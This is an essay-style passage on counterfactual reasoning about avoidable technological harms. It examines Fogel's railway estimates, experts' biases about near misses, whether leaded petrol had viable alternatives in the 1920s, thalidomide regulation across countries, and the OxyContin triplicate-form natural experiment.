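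Suppose railways carry 10 million tons of grain at $4 a ton, and boats and wagons would charge $6. Moving the same grain without railways would cost an extra $20 million. This overstates the loss, because farmers would ship less at the higher price. If they shipped 8 million tons, they would pay an extra $16 million. The other 2 million tons were worth sending at $4 but not at $6, so farmers would lose at most $2 a ton on them, or $4 million. The loss is therefore between $16 million and $20 million. For this reason, Fogel treated his own estimate of the loss without railways as an upper limit.

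Most of Fogel's work was estimating what it would have cost to move freight without railroads. He had to allow for slower journeys, damaged cargo, extra storage while canals were frozen, and long wagon trips between farms and the nearest water. For farm goods in 1890, he put the loss at about 2.7% of gross national product (GNP), or 1.8% if people had adapted by building about 5,000 miles of new canals and improving the roads. He estimated that the loss on all freight would have been less than 5% of GNP.

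Later economists have revised these figures upwards. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured how much farmland rose in value as railways gave each county better access to markets. They estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, costing about 3.2% of GNP a year, and that new canals would have made up little of the loss. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later studied manufacturing and put the loss in national productivity at around a quarter. They argue that American factories were producing too little, so the extra output that railways encouraged was worth much more than it cost to make. This is the main reason their figure is so much higher.

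All these studies start from the same antecedent, an America without railways in 1890. But they rest on different assumptions about how the economy worked, so their answers differ severalfold.

The philosopher Jon Elster criticised a different part of Fogel's argument, the suggestion that without railways, Americans would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster replied that a country with the technology to make cars would almost certainly have built railways too. Fogel's suggestion was therefore logically inconsistent, but as Tetlock and Belkin noted, this does not show that his conclusion was wrong.

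The historian Richard Evans is generally hostile to counterfactual history, but he defends Fogel. Evans argues that Fogel never said the railways might not have been built and was only measuring how much they contributed.

### Long chains of events

Lebow thinks that many of the proposed rules are too restrictive. Fearon would limit counterfactuals to causes that are close to their effects in time and, in some sense, in space. Elster and others want analysts to derive counterfactuals from good theories. Lebow replies that international relations has no generally accepted theories, and that assassinations, illnesses and misunderstandings lie outside any theory of politics. He adds that HIV researchers routinely assign arbitrary values to variables such as the infection rate to find out which measures would best limit the spread of the virus.

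This objection is strong in diplomatic history but weaker for technological harms, where part of the argument often rests on chemistry, engineering or medicine. An analyst may know quite precisely how a lower dose of a poison would have affected people's health, but much less about whether a company's directors would have agreed to lower the dose. It makes sense to apply strict standards to the first question and accept rougher evidence on the second.

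Lebow's own eight criteria focus more on what happens after the imagined change. In his example, Mozart lives to 65 and creates a style of music that holds back Romanticism. Nationalism is weaker as a result, and neither world war happens. If the story has five steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole story has about a 3% chance.

The same arithmetic applies to the five conditions that an avoidable harm must meet. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five hold only 33% of the time. However, there may be several ways to prevent a harm. If a safer substitute, a ban and a boycott each had an independent one-in-three chance of working, at least one would work 70% of the time. Such chances are rarely independent, because ignorance of the danger could block all three. Lebow therefore asks analysts to say whether they are predicting one particular alternative world,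 a group of similar ones, or any world other than the real one.

The effects of a changed event can also fade. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in England in 1588 and would almost certainly have conquered the country. But they expect that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because the next king of Spain was much less capable. An analyst who looked no further than 1589 would greatly overestimate the effect of the landing, just as one who stopped counting injuries too early would overestimate how many a delayed launch prevented.

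### Wishful thinking

Evans has called "what if" history "a waste of time". In *Altered Pasts* (2013), he accuses many of the people who write it of wishful thinking, because they imagine the past they would have preferred. Ferguson's claim about the First World War illustrates the critics' concern. He suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the fighting in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe could have become something like today's European Union. Lebow objects that Germany would have had to defeat both France and Russia and then govern so generously that its neighbours accepted its dominance, and that Ferguson offers no reason to expect this.

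People who argue about technology have similar temptations. Campaigners for stricter rules gain from claiming that one simple decision would have prevented a harm, and companies gain from claiming that nothing would have. This is a good reason to distrust either side's counterfactual until that side has stated and defended its connecting principles, but it does not show that the counterfactual is false.

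Richards's more basic objection is that historical events affect one another in so many ways that removing an important cause must have consequences nobody can predict. Zhao replies that some parts of the past are less interconnected than others, and that following the minimal-rewrite rule leads analysts towards those parts. Changing a machine guard, for instance, has fewer side effects than changing a government. Zhao offers this as a hypothesis for historians to check case by case.

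### The interventionist reply

Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that scholars have worried too much about how the imagined change in a counterfactual could have come about. He relies on the philosopher James Woodward's idea of an intervention, which changes one thing without affecting the outcome by any other route. For example, a barometer's reading often drops before a storm because the air pressure has dropped. Pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm.

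On this view, a counterfactual is sound if the analyst specifies an intervention and has good evidence that the outcome depends on what it changes. The intervention need not have been likely, which answers the objection that Fogel's America could never have existed. The view also avoids the problem with Khong's study, because the analyst can stipulate that Chamberlain's policy changed and British rearmament did not.

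Assuming a change does not show that anyone could have made it. To judge whether a harm was avoidable, an analyst needs a clean intervention to estimate what the safer choice would have achieved, and a realistic antecedent to show that someone could have chosen it. Virmajoki's account is convincing about the intervention, but it was not designed to settle whether the antecedent is realistic.

He also accepts that the consequences are hard to trace. A single change has many effects, each with effects of its own, and outside events can interfere at any stage. He doubts that analysts will often agree about these chains of effects, but he thinks they can at least state their assumptions openly enough for others to check.

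### How experts judge near misses

Experts do not apply these rules impartially. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) examined how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly took a different course. They tended to reject such a claim if it undermined their preferred explanation of the past. They were more willing to accept one that excused a failed prediction, because it let them say they had almost been right. Both tendencies were stronger in experts with a greater need for simple, definite answers.

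In 2001, Tetlock and Lebow published experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In one, they asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful outcome became inevitable, and also when all more violent outcomes became impossible. These questions are logically equivalent, because if peace has a 70% chance on some day, violence must have a 30% chance. Yet the experts judged the outcome to be substantially less certain when they thought about the violent alternatives.

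Another experiment compared three groups of experts. The first only judged how inevitable the outcome was. The second first received a list of three points at which events might have gone differently, and the third also received arguments for why each was plausible. Lebow reports that the more detail the experts received about the alternatives, the more contingent they judged the outcome to be. In a related survey, the specialists who most valued general theories were the most dismissive of counterfactuals. They were also the most likely to suggest later events that would have returned history to its original course.

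The added detail may have helped people overcome hindsight bias by reminding them how uncertain events once looked, but it may also have misled them. In an earlier study by Lee Ross and colleagues, people who read imaginary accounts of patients' later lives judged the events in them more likely, even after the researchers told them the accounts were hypothetical. Lebow acknowledges that detailed counterfactuals use one bias to reduce another.

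These results do not show which group of experts was closest to the truth. They do suggest that a vivid list of missed chances to prevent a technological harm will make the harm seem more avoidable, even if none of those chances was real. A fairer procedure would be to also describe, in as much detail, how the harm might have happened anyway.

### Eliminating bad counterfactuals

*Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (Maar, 2014) describes a study of New Zealand in which Giselle Byrnes reasons by elimination. She asks what would have happened if Maori chiefs had not signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, and compares four possible outcomes. She thinks full Maori independence unlikely because the country's rich resources would have attracted colonisers. Britain could not afford to conquer the country by force, and there is little evidence that France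 or the United States was willing and able to control large areas. Byrnes concludes that Britain would most probably have ruled the areas where its settlers lived, while Maori ruled the rest.

The evidence counts against three of the outcomes, but it doesn't show that the fourth would have happened. Byrnes recognises that she did not examine every possible outcome. Maar notes that counterfactual historians often don't explain how they decide which outcome is most plausible. He thinks counterfactual history is most useful for weighing the importance of different causes.

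An analyst can reject a counterfactual about a technological harm if it depends on knowledge that nobody could have had, if its assumptions contradict each other, or if it ends just before a rival would have brought the danger back. A counterfactual that passes these tests may still be wrong. Lebow says that his criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate the rest. If a substitute was never sold, no rule can establish what its injury rate would have been.

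## Whether a safer alternative existed: leaded petrol in the 1920s

Leaded petrol is easier to judge than most cases because several possible substitutes were on sale in the 1920s. Some drivers could buy petrol mixed with alcohol or benzene, and at least one large refiner sold a lead-free petrol that resisted knock. People still disagree about whether any of these could have replaced lead across the United States, and whether anyone with the power to choose them would have.

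### Why engines knocked

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. The flame should spread smoothly through the cylinder. Smil (2023) explains in *Hitting the Books* that an engine knocks when some of the mixture explodes by itself before the flame arrives. The resulting shock waves make a pinging noise and can eventually break piston rings or melt pistons.

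Higher compression gets more power out of each gallon but makes knock more likely, so early carmakers kept compression low. Ford's Model T squeezed its mixture of fuel and air to only about a quarter of its original volume. Low compression wasted fuel at a time when geologists thought American oil might run out within a few decades.

Tetraethyl lead let engines run at higher compression on ordinary petrol. It breaks up in the heat of the cylinder and forms fine lead oxide particles, which interrupt the reactions that lead to an early explosion. Kovarik gives the necessary dose as 2 to 4 grams per gallon. The chemical company DuPont charged about $2 a pound, so three grams cost roughly 1.3 cents. A refiner needed about a pint and a half of ethyl alcohol (ethanol) per gallon for the same effect.

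### The decision, 1921 to 1926

The engineer Thomas Midgley led the search for a cure for engine knock under Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM). *The Ethyl Controversy* (Kovarik, 1993) uses files from Midgley's office to show that the two men had found several cures before lead. In 1918 they listed pure ethanol as the most effective anti-knock fuel. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. On 9 December his team tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine and the knocking stopped.

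Warnings reached Midgley throughout 1922. One came from Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years and said it had killed one of his colleagues. That October, the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), a senior official wanted the service to run its own experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley, who was suffering from lead poisoning himself that winter, replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental results.

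Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, on the condition that the bureau kept quiet about its progress. In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive. Ethyl soon obtained the right to approve anything the bureau published about the tests.

In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others became seriously ill, some with hallucinations. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at GM's and DuPont's plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets seemed unlikely. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial disease, criticised the bureau's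 animal tests because it had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect.

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington that month. He then appointed a committee of medical experts, which studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers in Ohio. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. Ethyl began selling it again that spring.

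### What people could have known

Everyone at the conference knew that lead was poisonous. They disagreed about whether the small amount in exhaust would build up enough to hurt people who never handled the pure compound.

*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 prediction by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost all petrol would contain lead before the public noticed. The conference also heard a reason to worry about hidden harm from a New York hospital director who had treated 39 of the Bayway workers. Some of them were still excreting lead even though a physical examination could detect no symptoms.

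Many public health officials disagreed with Henderson. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist in Ohio, argued that any poisonings should have shown up during 27 months of sales. Rosner and Markowitz found that Hayhurst was secretly a consultant to Ethyl. His argument was weak in any case, because 27 months is too short to rule out a slow poison.

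The committee's results did not settle the question. Kovarik reproduces a draft table that gives the share of men in each group with stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead:

| Group | Men | With stippled cells | With clinical signs of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 12% | 0% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 12% | 0% |
| Garage workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 24% | 0% |
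| Garage workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 46% | 0% |
| Workers in lead-using factories | 61 | 93% | 23% |

The drivers' results are reassuring, but the garage workers' are not. The two groups of garage workers differed, at about 26 of 57 men against 5 of 21. In groups this small, that difference could be due to chance, so the natural next step was to test more garage workers for longer. The committee warned that wider use might create dangers its study had missed, and it urged Congress to pay for more research. Congress never did, and Ethyl funded most of the later work.

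The committee also had little direct evidence about lead in the air of city streets. One member estimated the public's exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine. Independent researchers found far higher concentrations when they measured city air in the 1960s. Rougher measurements were possible much earlier, since Midgley already had a study of the lead in a month's dust from an engine-testing garage.

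An inquiry in the 1920s could probably have found signs of chronic poisoning from lead dust. It could not have found the effect of low doses on children's intelligence, but keeping lead out of petrol to protect garage workers would also have protected children from that harm.

### The alternatives and their costs

Kovarik collected approximate figures for the fuels on sale in the 1920s and 1930s. The figures are based on assumed wholesale prices of 10 cents a gallon for ordinary petrol and 25 cents for alcohol. The octane rating measures resistance to knock.

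| Fuel | Octane rating | Wholesale cost per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary petrol | 56 | 10 cents |
| Petrol with tetraethyl lead | 68 | 13 cents |
| Petrol with 40% benzene | 68 | 14 cents |
| Petrol with 10% ethanol | 65 | 11.5 cents |
| Petrol with 20% ethanol | about 75 | 13 cents |
| Petrol with iron carbonyl | 80 | 13 cents |

The ratings are rough because an additive's effect depends on the petrol. Elsewhere Kovarik says a 10% ethanol blend had only about half of lead's effect. But tests for the Department of Agriculture in 1933 supported his main comparison. In those tests, 20% ethanol performed slightly better than lead.

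Drivers would therefore have paid about the same for leaded petrol as for a 20% ethanol blend, but the seller would have made much more from the lead. The lead in a gallon cost a cent or two, and Midgley expected to make 3 cents a gallon from it. With ethanol, the extra 3 cents would have gone on the alcohol. Some oil companies put the price of alcohol at 40 cents a gallon, which would have raised the cost of the 20% blend to 16 cents.

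#### Ethanol

European countries had used alcohol as motor fuel since the early 1900s. A US Commerce Department report published five days before the 1925 conference described alcohol fuels in about two dozen countries. Ethanol blends therefore pass Schatzberg's test, which requires that people actually planned or built the alternative.

Alcohol blends also had a technical drawback, since they separate if water gets into the tank. The industry later said that separation made cars run unevenly when Standard Oil tried a 25% blend in Baltimore in 1923. Adding a little benzene or another "binder" prevents separation, as Midgley told fellow engineers in 1921. Kovarik found no published report of the Baltimore trial, so it is hard to tell whether the trial tested the fuel fairly.

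Prohibition, which began in 1920, was a further obstacle. Officials feared that people would drink fuel alcohol, and even GM's laboratory struggled to get alcohol for its experiments. But Prohibition also left distillers looking for new customers.

Smil emphasises three other disadvantages: ethanol cost more than petrol, too little was available, and making more would have used a significant share of the country's crops. GM hoped to avoid the last problem by making ethanol from straw and wood, but Midgley said in 1921 that this would cost $2 a gallon. Smil notes that making fuel from such waste has disappointed its supporters even in this century.

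#### How much ethanol a blend would have needed

The United States produced about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol in 1921. Kovarik reports petrol demand of 8.3 billion gallons a year at the time, but a benzene estimate he quotes implies about 4.5 billion. The table uses both figures.

| Use of ethanol | If petrol demand was 4.5 billion gallons | If petrol demand was 8.3 billion gallons |
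|---|---|---|
| 10% in all petrol | 450 million gallons | 830 million gallons |
| 20% in all petrol | 900 million gallons | 1,660 million gallons |
| 10% in one-fifth of petrol | 90 million gallons | 166 million gallons |
| 20% in one-fifth of petrol | 180 million gallons | 332 million gallons |

Putting a 10% ethanol blend in every car was impossible in 1923, because it would have required between four and a half and eight times the country's output of industrial alcohol, which already had other buyers. But nobody planned to put lead in every car at first, either. Most engines had low compression and could run on ordinary petrol, and Midgley based his profit forecast on a fifth of the market. Supplying that fifth with a 10% ethanol blend would have required roughly one to two times the 1921 output of industrial alcohol each year, and a 20% blend two to three times.

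The United States had enough crops to make alcohol for blending with petrol. Thomas Boyd, a chemist at General Motors, calculated that replacing all petrol with alcohol would take 46% of the country's foodstuffs. By that measure, a 20% blend in all petrol would have taken about 9%, and a 10% blend less than 5%. American farmers also had surplus grain after the First World War.

Distillery capacity was the tighter limit, and distilleries took time and money to build. During the Second World War the United States added more than 600 million gallons of annual alcohol capacity, mostly to make synthetic rubber and aviation fuel. This shows the country could build capacity quickly, but the government needed the alcohol for the war and would have paid almost any price. A private company in 1923 would have had to persuade investors that drivers would keep buying its blend after oil became cheap again.

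Midwestern companies tried selling petrol blended with ethanol in the 1930s. The best-known blend, Agrol, sold at the same price as leaded petrol at about 2,000 filling stations, but dealers and wholesalers paid an extra cent to handle it. Its main plant closed in 1939, partly because of price, but also because Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers who sold alcohol blends. The Supreme Court ruled against Ethyl's licensing system in 1940. Agrol's failure therefore strongly suggests that ethanol was at a disadvantage, but it is only weak evidence that ethanol would have failed in a fair market.

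#### Benzene, better refining and iron

Benzene was easier to sell, and Standard Oil's benzene blend was popular around Baltimore and Washington. In September 1925 Frank Howard, a Standard Oil executive, told Kettering privately that such blends resisted knock at least as well as leaded petrol. But refiners needed a lot of benzene to make them. Boyd estimated that even using all the coal mined in the United States would yield only 900 million gallons of benzene a year. At 40% per gallon, that would treat about 2.25 billion gallons of petrol.

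Benzene is also poisonous. Hamilton warned of this in 1922 and was particularly worried about benzene in motor fuel. At the 1925 conference, the Bureau of Mines reported that benzene blends were more toxic to guinea pigs than leaded petrol. The test measured only immediate poisoning, which was not Henderson's main concern about lead. But scientists now know that benzene causes leukaemia, and a recent review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, warns countries against using it to replace lead. Unlike lead, however, benzene breaks down in the environment. Replacing lead with benzene would probably have reduced the total harm, but by less than replacing it with ethanol.

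The best evidence that a large American company could do without lead comes from Sun Oil. By 1926 it was selling Blue Sunoco, which had an octane rating of 70 to 73 and so roughly matched leaded petrol. Sun used heat and pressure to break heavy oil into lighter fuel, and it started with crude oil naturally rich in benzene and similar chemicals. Not every refiner could get such crude, and some of the refining methods were subject to patent disputes. Still, Sun competed without lead for years, and by the late 1930s Sunoco was the only major American brand that contained none.

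Iron carbonyl, an additive made by the German company I.G. Farben, looked even better in tests, and treating a gallon with it cost half as much as with lead. GM said it wore engines out, which I.G. Farben denied. Kovarik suspects both sides exaggerated. The Germans wanted tetraethyl lead for aircraft in the 1930s, which suggests iron carbonyl was not as good as they claimed.

Carmakers could also have kept engine compression low for a few more years. That would have wasted petrol when people feared an oil shortage. The shortage never came, because prospectors opened large new fields in the late 1920s, but nobody could have relied on that in 1923.

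Together, these options could probably have supplied the limited market for high-compression fuel in the mid-1920s. It is much less certain that they could have matched lead in nearly every American car by the late 1930s without higher prices or less efficient engines.

### Who could have refused

GM had the most direct power over leaded petrol, and it might plausibly have waited. Its president, Alfred Sloan, was unenthusiastic about lead at first because he expected Kettering's laboratory to find something better soon. Midgley was so upset by the deaths of two GM workers in April 1924 that he considered giving up the programme.

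GM could also have kept leaded petrol off the American market for years. It applied for patents on the use of tetraethyl lead in petrol, and American patents then ran for 17 years after they were granted. While GM's patents were in force, no rival could legally have sold leaded petrol in the United States without its permission. Leaded petrol is therefore a poor example of a technology that someone else would have sold immediately if its inventor had refused to. However, the patents would have expired in the 1940s, and air forces would probably have wanted leaded fuel for their aircraft before then.

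GM had strong reasons to go ahead with leaded petrol. Midgley forecast that it would bring in about $36 million a year. DuPont, which owned a large share of GM, wanted to move fast and stay ahead of competitors. Anyone could make ethanol, so GM could not have controlled that market as it could the one for leaded petrol, although Midgley applied for a patent on one alcohol blend.

Cities and states could ban sales, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. Kovarik thinks the federal government was too weak at the time to impose one. But Ethyl had already stopped selling, and its medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, had promised the conference that sales would end if anyone showed a real hazard. An unfavourable report from the committee in 1926 would therefore have put great pressure on the company even without a new law.

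### Why historians disagree

Most early histories described leaded petrol as a triumph of research. Some later writers on lead's dangers also accepted that leaded petrol was necessary. According to one 1986 textbook, nobody had found a cost-effective alternative.

Kovarik's strongest evidence against this view is that the inventors contradicted themselves. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that lead was the only material available, although he had driven on an alcohol blend and published research on its benefits. Howard defended lead as essential at the conference in May, four months before he sent Kettering a list of three substitutes already on the market. According to the *New York World*, the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that such additives were outside the conference's scope.

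These contradictions show that the companies misled the public about whether alternatives existed, but not that the alternatives could have met the whole country's needs. Kettering's statement at the conference was more careful than Midgley's. He acknowledged that alcohols and benzene-like chemicals prevented knock, but said the industry could not get the same result with the great volume of ordinary petrol. This was misleading if the aim was a premium fuel for some cars, but closer to the truth if every car was to use it.

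Kovarik and Smil disagree less than they appear to. Smil accepts that GM knew of alternatives and that a 20% ethanol blend would have taken only about 9% of grain and sugar crops. He puts more weight on the difficulty of creating a new industry, and lists GM's inability to control that industry among the reasons GM chose lead. Another critic told Kovarik in 2007 that ethanol takes more energy to make than it provides. Even if true, this would matter much more for a fuel meant to replace oil than for an additive meant to prevent knock.

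According to Kovarik, the historian Alan Loeb sees lead as a way for GM to compete with Ford. In the early 1920s Ford sold nearly half of all American cars, most of them cheap and simple. At GM, Sloan wanted to win customers with comfort, style and power, and powerful engines needed better fuel. If Loeb is right, lead was a commercial choice rather than a technical necessity. But his account also makes it less likely that GM would have voluntarily refused to use lead, because the company would have given up an advantage over its main rival.

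Rosner and Markowitz focus on how industry influenced the science. They show that Ethyl could veto the Bureau of Mines' publications and funded most of the research after 1926. Yet in 1989 they wrote that tetraethyl lead made the modern car possible, which is close to the view Kovarik rejects. Their evidence is mainly about whether regulators could have learned more, while Kovarik's is mainly about what the companies could have sold instead. Both could be right that the harm was avoidable without agreeing on when.

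### Which different decision the evidence supports best

The most ambitious counterfactual is that GM never sold the lead additive. This would have prevented the most harm, but it assumes that GM would have given up its most profitable option before any workers had died, and that ethanol or better refining could have kept pace with demand for decades. The evidence that they could have met demand is reasonably good for the first few years but gets weaker after that.

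A delay for independent study is much better supported and follows the minimal-rewrite rule closely. Officials at the Public Health Service discussed running their own experiments in 1922, and the Surgeon General could have insisted on them before sales spread. In 1926, leaded petrol was already off the market, so the committee only needed to recommend that it stay off until a longer study was finished. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, complained privately that the committee risked presenting "a half-baked report".

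The actual suspension also gives some idea of what a longer delay might have done. While leaded petrol was off the market, refiners turned increasingly to other ways of preventing knock. Gulf introduced a benzene fuel in 1925, and Texaco and Sinclair also sold lead-free premium petrol. A few more years might have given these fuels the kind of early advantage Arthur describes. But nearly all the big refiners later switched to lead, and they might have done so even after a longer delay because it was cheap.

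A three-year delay alone would have prevented less than 5% of the harm, because Americans used leaded petrol for about 60 years after 1926 and traffic was light in the 1920s. The delay could have prevented much more if the study had found lead building up in garage workers and persuaded states to keep their bans. Nobody can say how likely that was, since the committee's own results were ambiguous.

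The case that a safer alternative existed is strongest for an earlier phase-out, because refiners had much better ways of raising octane after the Second World War. But officials would have needed a reason to act sooner. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) dates the first federal health-based limit on lead in petrol to December 1973, nearly 48 years after the committee asked Congress to pay for further research. That independent research might have given officials a reason to act decades earlier, so an earlier phase-out is best seen as a possible result of it, not as a separate choice open to anyone in the 1920s.

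## Comparing places that made different choices

Governments often make different decisions about the same product at about the same time. If similar places had the same technology but suffered very different amounts of harm, the harm must have depended partly on how people sold, regulated or used it.

Comparing two places that made different choices is informative only when they would have had similar outcomes if they had made the same choice, and nobody can observe that directly.

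### Thalidomide in four countries

In 1957 Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in West Germany, and a British company followed in 1958. Many women took it for morning sickness. According to MyJoyOnline, the drug can stop a baby's limbs from developing properly, and sometimes the eyes, ears and internal organs too.

The United States required government approval for new medicines at the time, but West Germany and Britain did not. According to a chronology by the Associated Press (2012), the US Food and Drug Administration demanded a toxicity study of thalidomide in 1960 and did not approve the drug during that decade. Frances Kelsey, who handled the application, kept returning it as incomplete until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. East Germany never licensed the drug.

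| Country | Legal sale | Affected births |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1957 to November 1961 | Estimates range from about 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Britain | 1958 to December 1961 | Perhaps 2,000 |
| East Germany | None | Very few |
| United States | None in the 1960s | 17 known |

The United States had some thalidomide cases, partly because the company that hoped to sell the drug there had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients. Comparing what people took is therefore safer than comparing what officials decided.

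In Hamburg in 1961, about 0.17% of newborns had the kinds of malformation that thalidomide causes. Americans had about 4.3 million babies that year, so the same rate would have meant more than 7,000 affected births. Hamburg is probably a poor guide to the United States, because Germans could buy the drug without a prescription. But even a tenth of Hamburg's rate would have meant over 700 affected births in one year.

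Thalidomide also provides unusually clear evidence about how long the harm lasted. The drug does its damage between about the 27th and 40th days after conception. Grünenthal withdrew it in late November 1961, so women who were at that stage of pregnancy then would have given birth the following July. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* reports that German cases fell sharply after July and August 1962, and that the epidemic ended at different times in different countries, following each country's withdrawal. Other kinds of malformation had not become more common in Hamburg, so a general rise in birth defects can't explain the epidemic.

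Grünenthal received its first warning about deformities in 1959, according to the Associated Press. The warning was one gynaecologist's suspicion, not proof, but most of the affected births came later, so withdrawing the drug then would have prevented most of the harm.

### When countries gave up leaded petrol

Countries that refused leaded petrol are much harder to find. According to *The global end of leaded petrol*, published by the oil industry association Ipieca, almost all petrol in the world contained lead by the 1970s. No large country built up its car traffic without lead, so comparing countries reveals little about whether people could have avoided adopting it. Evidence on that question has to come from rival fuels such as Blue Sunoco.

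Countries stopped using leaded petrol at very different times. In Our World in Data's *Leaded petrol bans in road vehicles* (2021), national bans run from 1986 to 2021, although the exact year is missing for some countries. Our World in Data notes elsewhere that Japan was the first to ban it completely and Algeria the last. According to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, most former Soviet states and most of the Middle East had stopped by 2003, most of Africa by 2006 and the Asia-Pacific region by 2007. Algeria had planned to keep selling leaded petrol until the end of 2021, but its stocks ran out by July.

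The first and last bans on leaded petrol were 35 years apart. Suppose a country burned leaded petrol for 70 years and could have stopped halfway through. If its drivers used the same amount every year, stopping then would have kept half of the lead out of the air. If their use doubled every 20 years, it would have kept out about 77%, because they burned most of the petrol in the second half.

It is less clear whether a particular country could have stopped using leaded petrol in 1986. Rich countries had an extra reason to act, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting to new cars. Poorer countries had older cars and refineries. But most of Africa stopped within four years of the UN Environment Programme starting its campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, which suggests that cost was not an overwhelming obstacle by then.

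### Why countries are hard to compare

The small sample hardly matters in practice when comparing two countries that refused thalidomide with two that sold it. Almost any other difference between the countries could in principle explain the result, but the injuries were rare and distinctive and appeared when expected. Lead is harder to judge this way because the harm, lower IQ, is neither rare nor distinctive. Countries that banned lead early were often rich enough to have good schools and hospitals as well, and in a simple comparison of test scores, the benefits of those schools and hospitals would look like effects of the ban.

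Comparing East and West Germany reduces this problem, since their people shared a language and, until 1945, a country. But they lived under very different health systems and had different access to Western products.

Countries also copy one another. The British seller withdrew thalidomide within about a week of Grünenthal, so Britain's withdrawal was not an independent decision. Dozens of countries gave up lead during a single UN campaign, so they are not separate tests of whether a government would do so unprompted.

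Luck played a part in the American case. The law then let a company start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. The role of luck makes the comparison better evidence about the drug's effects, because the choice of reviewer is unlikely to have affected birth defects in any other way. But the case is then weaker evidence that American regulation could reliably prevent such harm. East Germany's refusal offsets this weakness a little, because a separate system also kept the drug out.

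### Natural experiments

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing places within one country. They look for a natural experiment, where law or accident exposed some places or people to a technology but not other, similar ones. A well-known recent example involves OxyContin, a strong painkiller that the American company Purdue Pharma launched in January 1996.

OxyContin contains oxycodone, a drug similar to morphine, in a tablet that releases it over 12 hours. People soon discovered that crushing the tablet released the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted OxyContin to family doctors for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, which doctors had rarely treated with opioids, and falsely claimed that the drug carried a low risk of abuse. Annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

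Overdose deaths also rose, but that alone does not show that OxyContin caused the increase. Doctors were changing how they treated pain, and many American communities were in economic decline. Because Purdue launched the drug nationwide, there was no obvious group of states without it.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found that the opioid crisis was much less severe in five states. When OxyContin appeared, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to use triplicate forms to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, including oxycodone. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. California had introduced its forms in 1939, so these laws were not a response to OxyContin.

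Purdue learned from focus groups in 1995 that doctors disliked both the paperwork and the scrutiny. Alpert and colleagues obtained the results through public records requests in states that had investigated or sued the company. The researchers Purdue hired recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". They expected doctors in triplicate states to write too few prescriptions to justify a separate marketing effort.

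These documents make the triplicate-form rule a plausible natural experiment, because they explain why it should have affected OxyContin in particular. They do not record how much Purdue spent in each state. Alpert and colleagues have spending data only from 2013 to 2016, when OxyContin payments to doctors were 44% to 71% higher per resident in the other states than in the triplicate states. Supply data begin earlier and show that in 2000 the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person.

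### How difference-in-differences works

Comparing overdose deaths in the two groups after 1996 would be misleading, because the triplicate states started with more of them, partly from cocaine. Comparing the other states before and after the launch would be misleading too, because deaths might have risen anyway. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by setting the change over time in an exposed group against the change in an unexposed one:

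effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Here is an example with invented death rates per 100,000 people:

| States | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Less exposed | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The effect is 6 − 2, or 4 deaths per 100,000. The exposed states would have had a rate of 6 instead of 10 if they had followed the same path as the others, so the avoidable share is 40%. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would have given an effect of 3, and looking only at the exposed states would have given 6.

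The method requires that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe whether this is true after the exposure begins, so researchers check whether the groups followed parallel trends beforehand and whether anything else made them diverge later.

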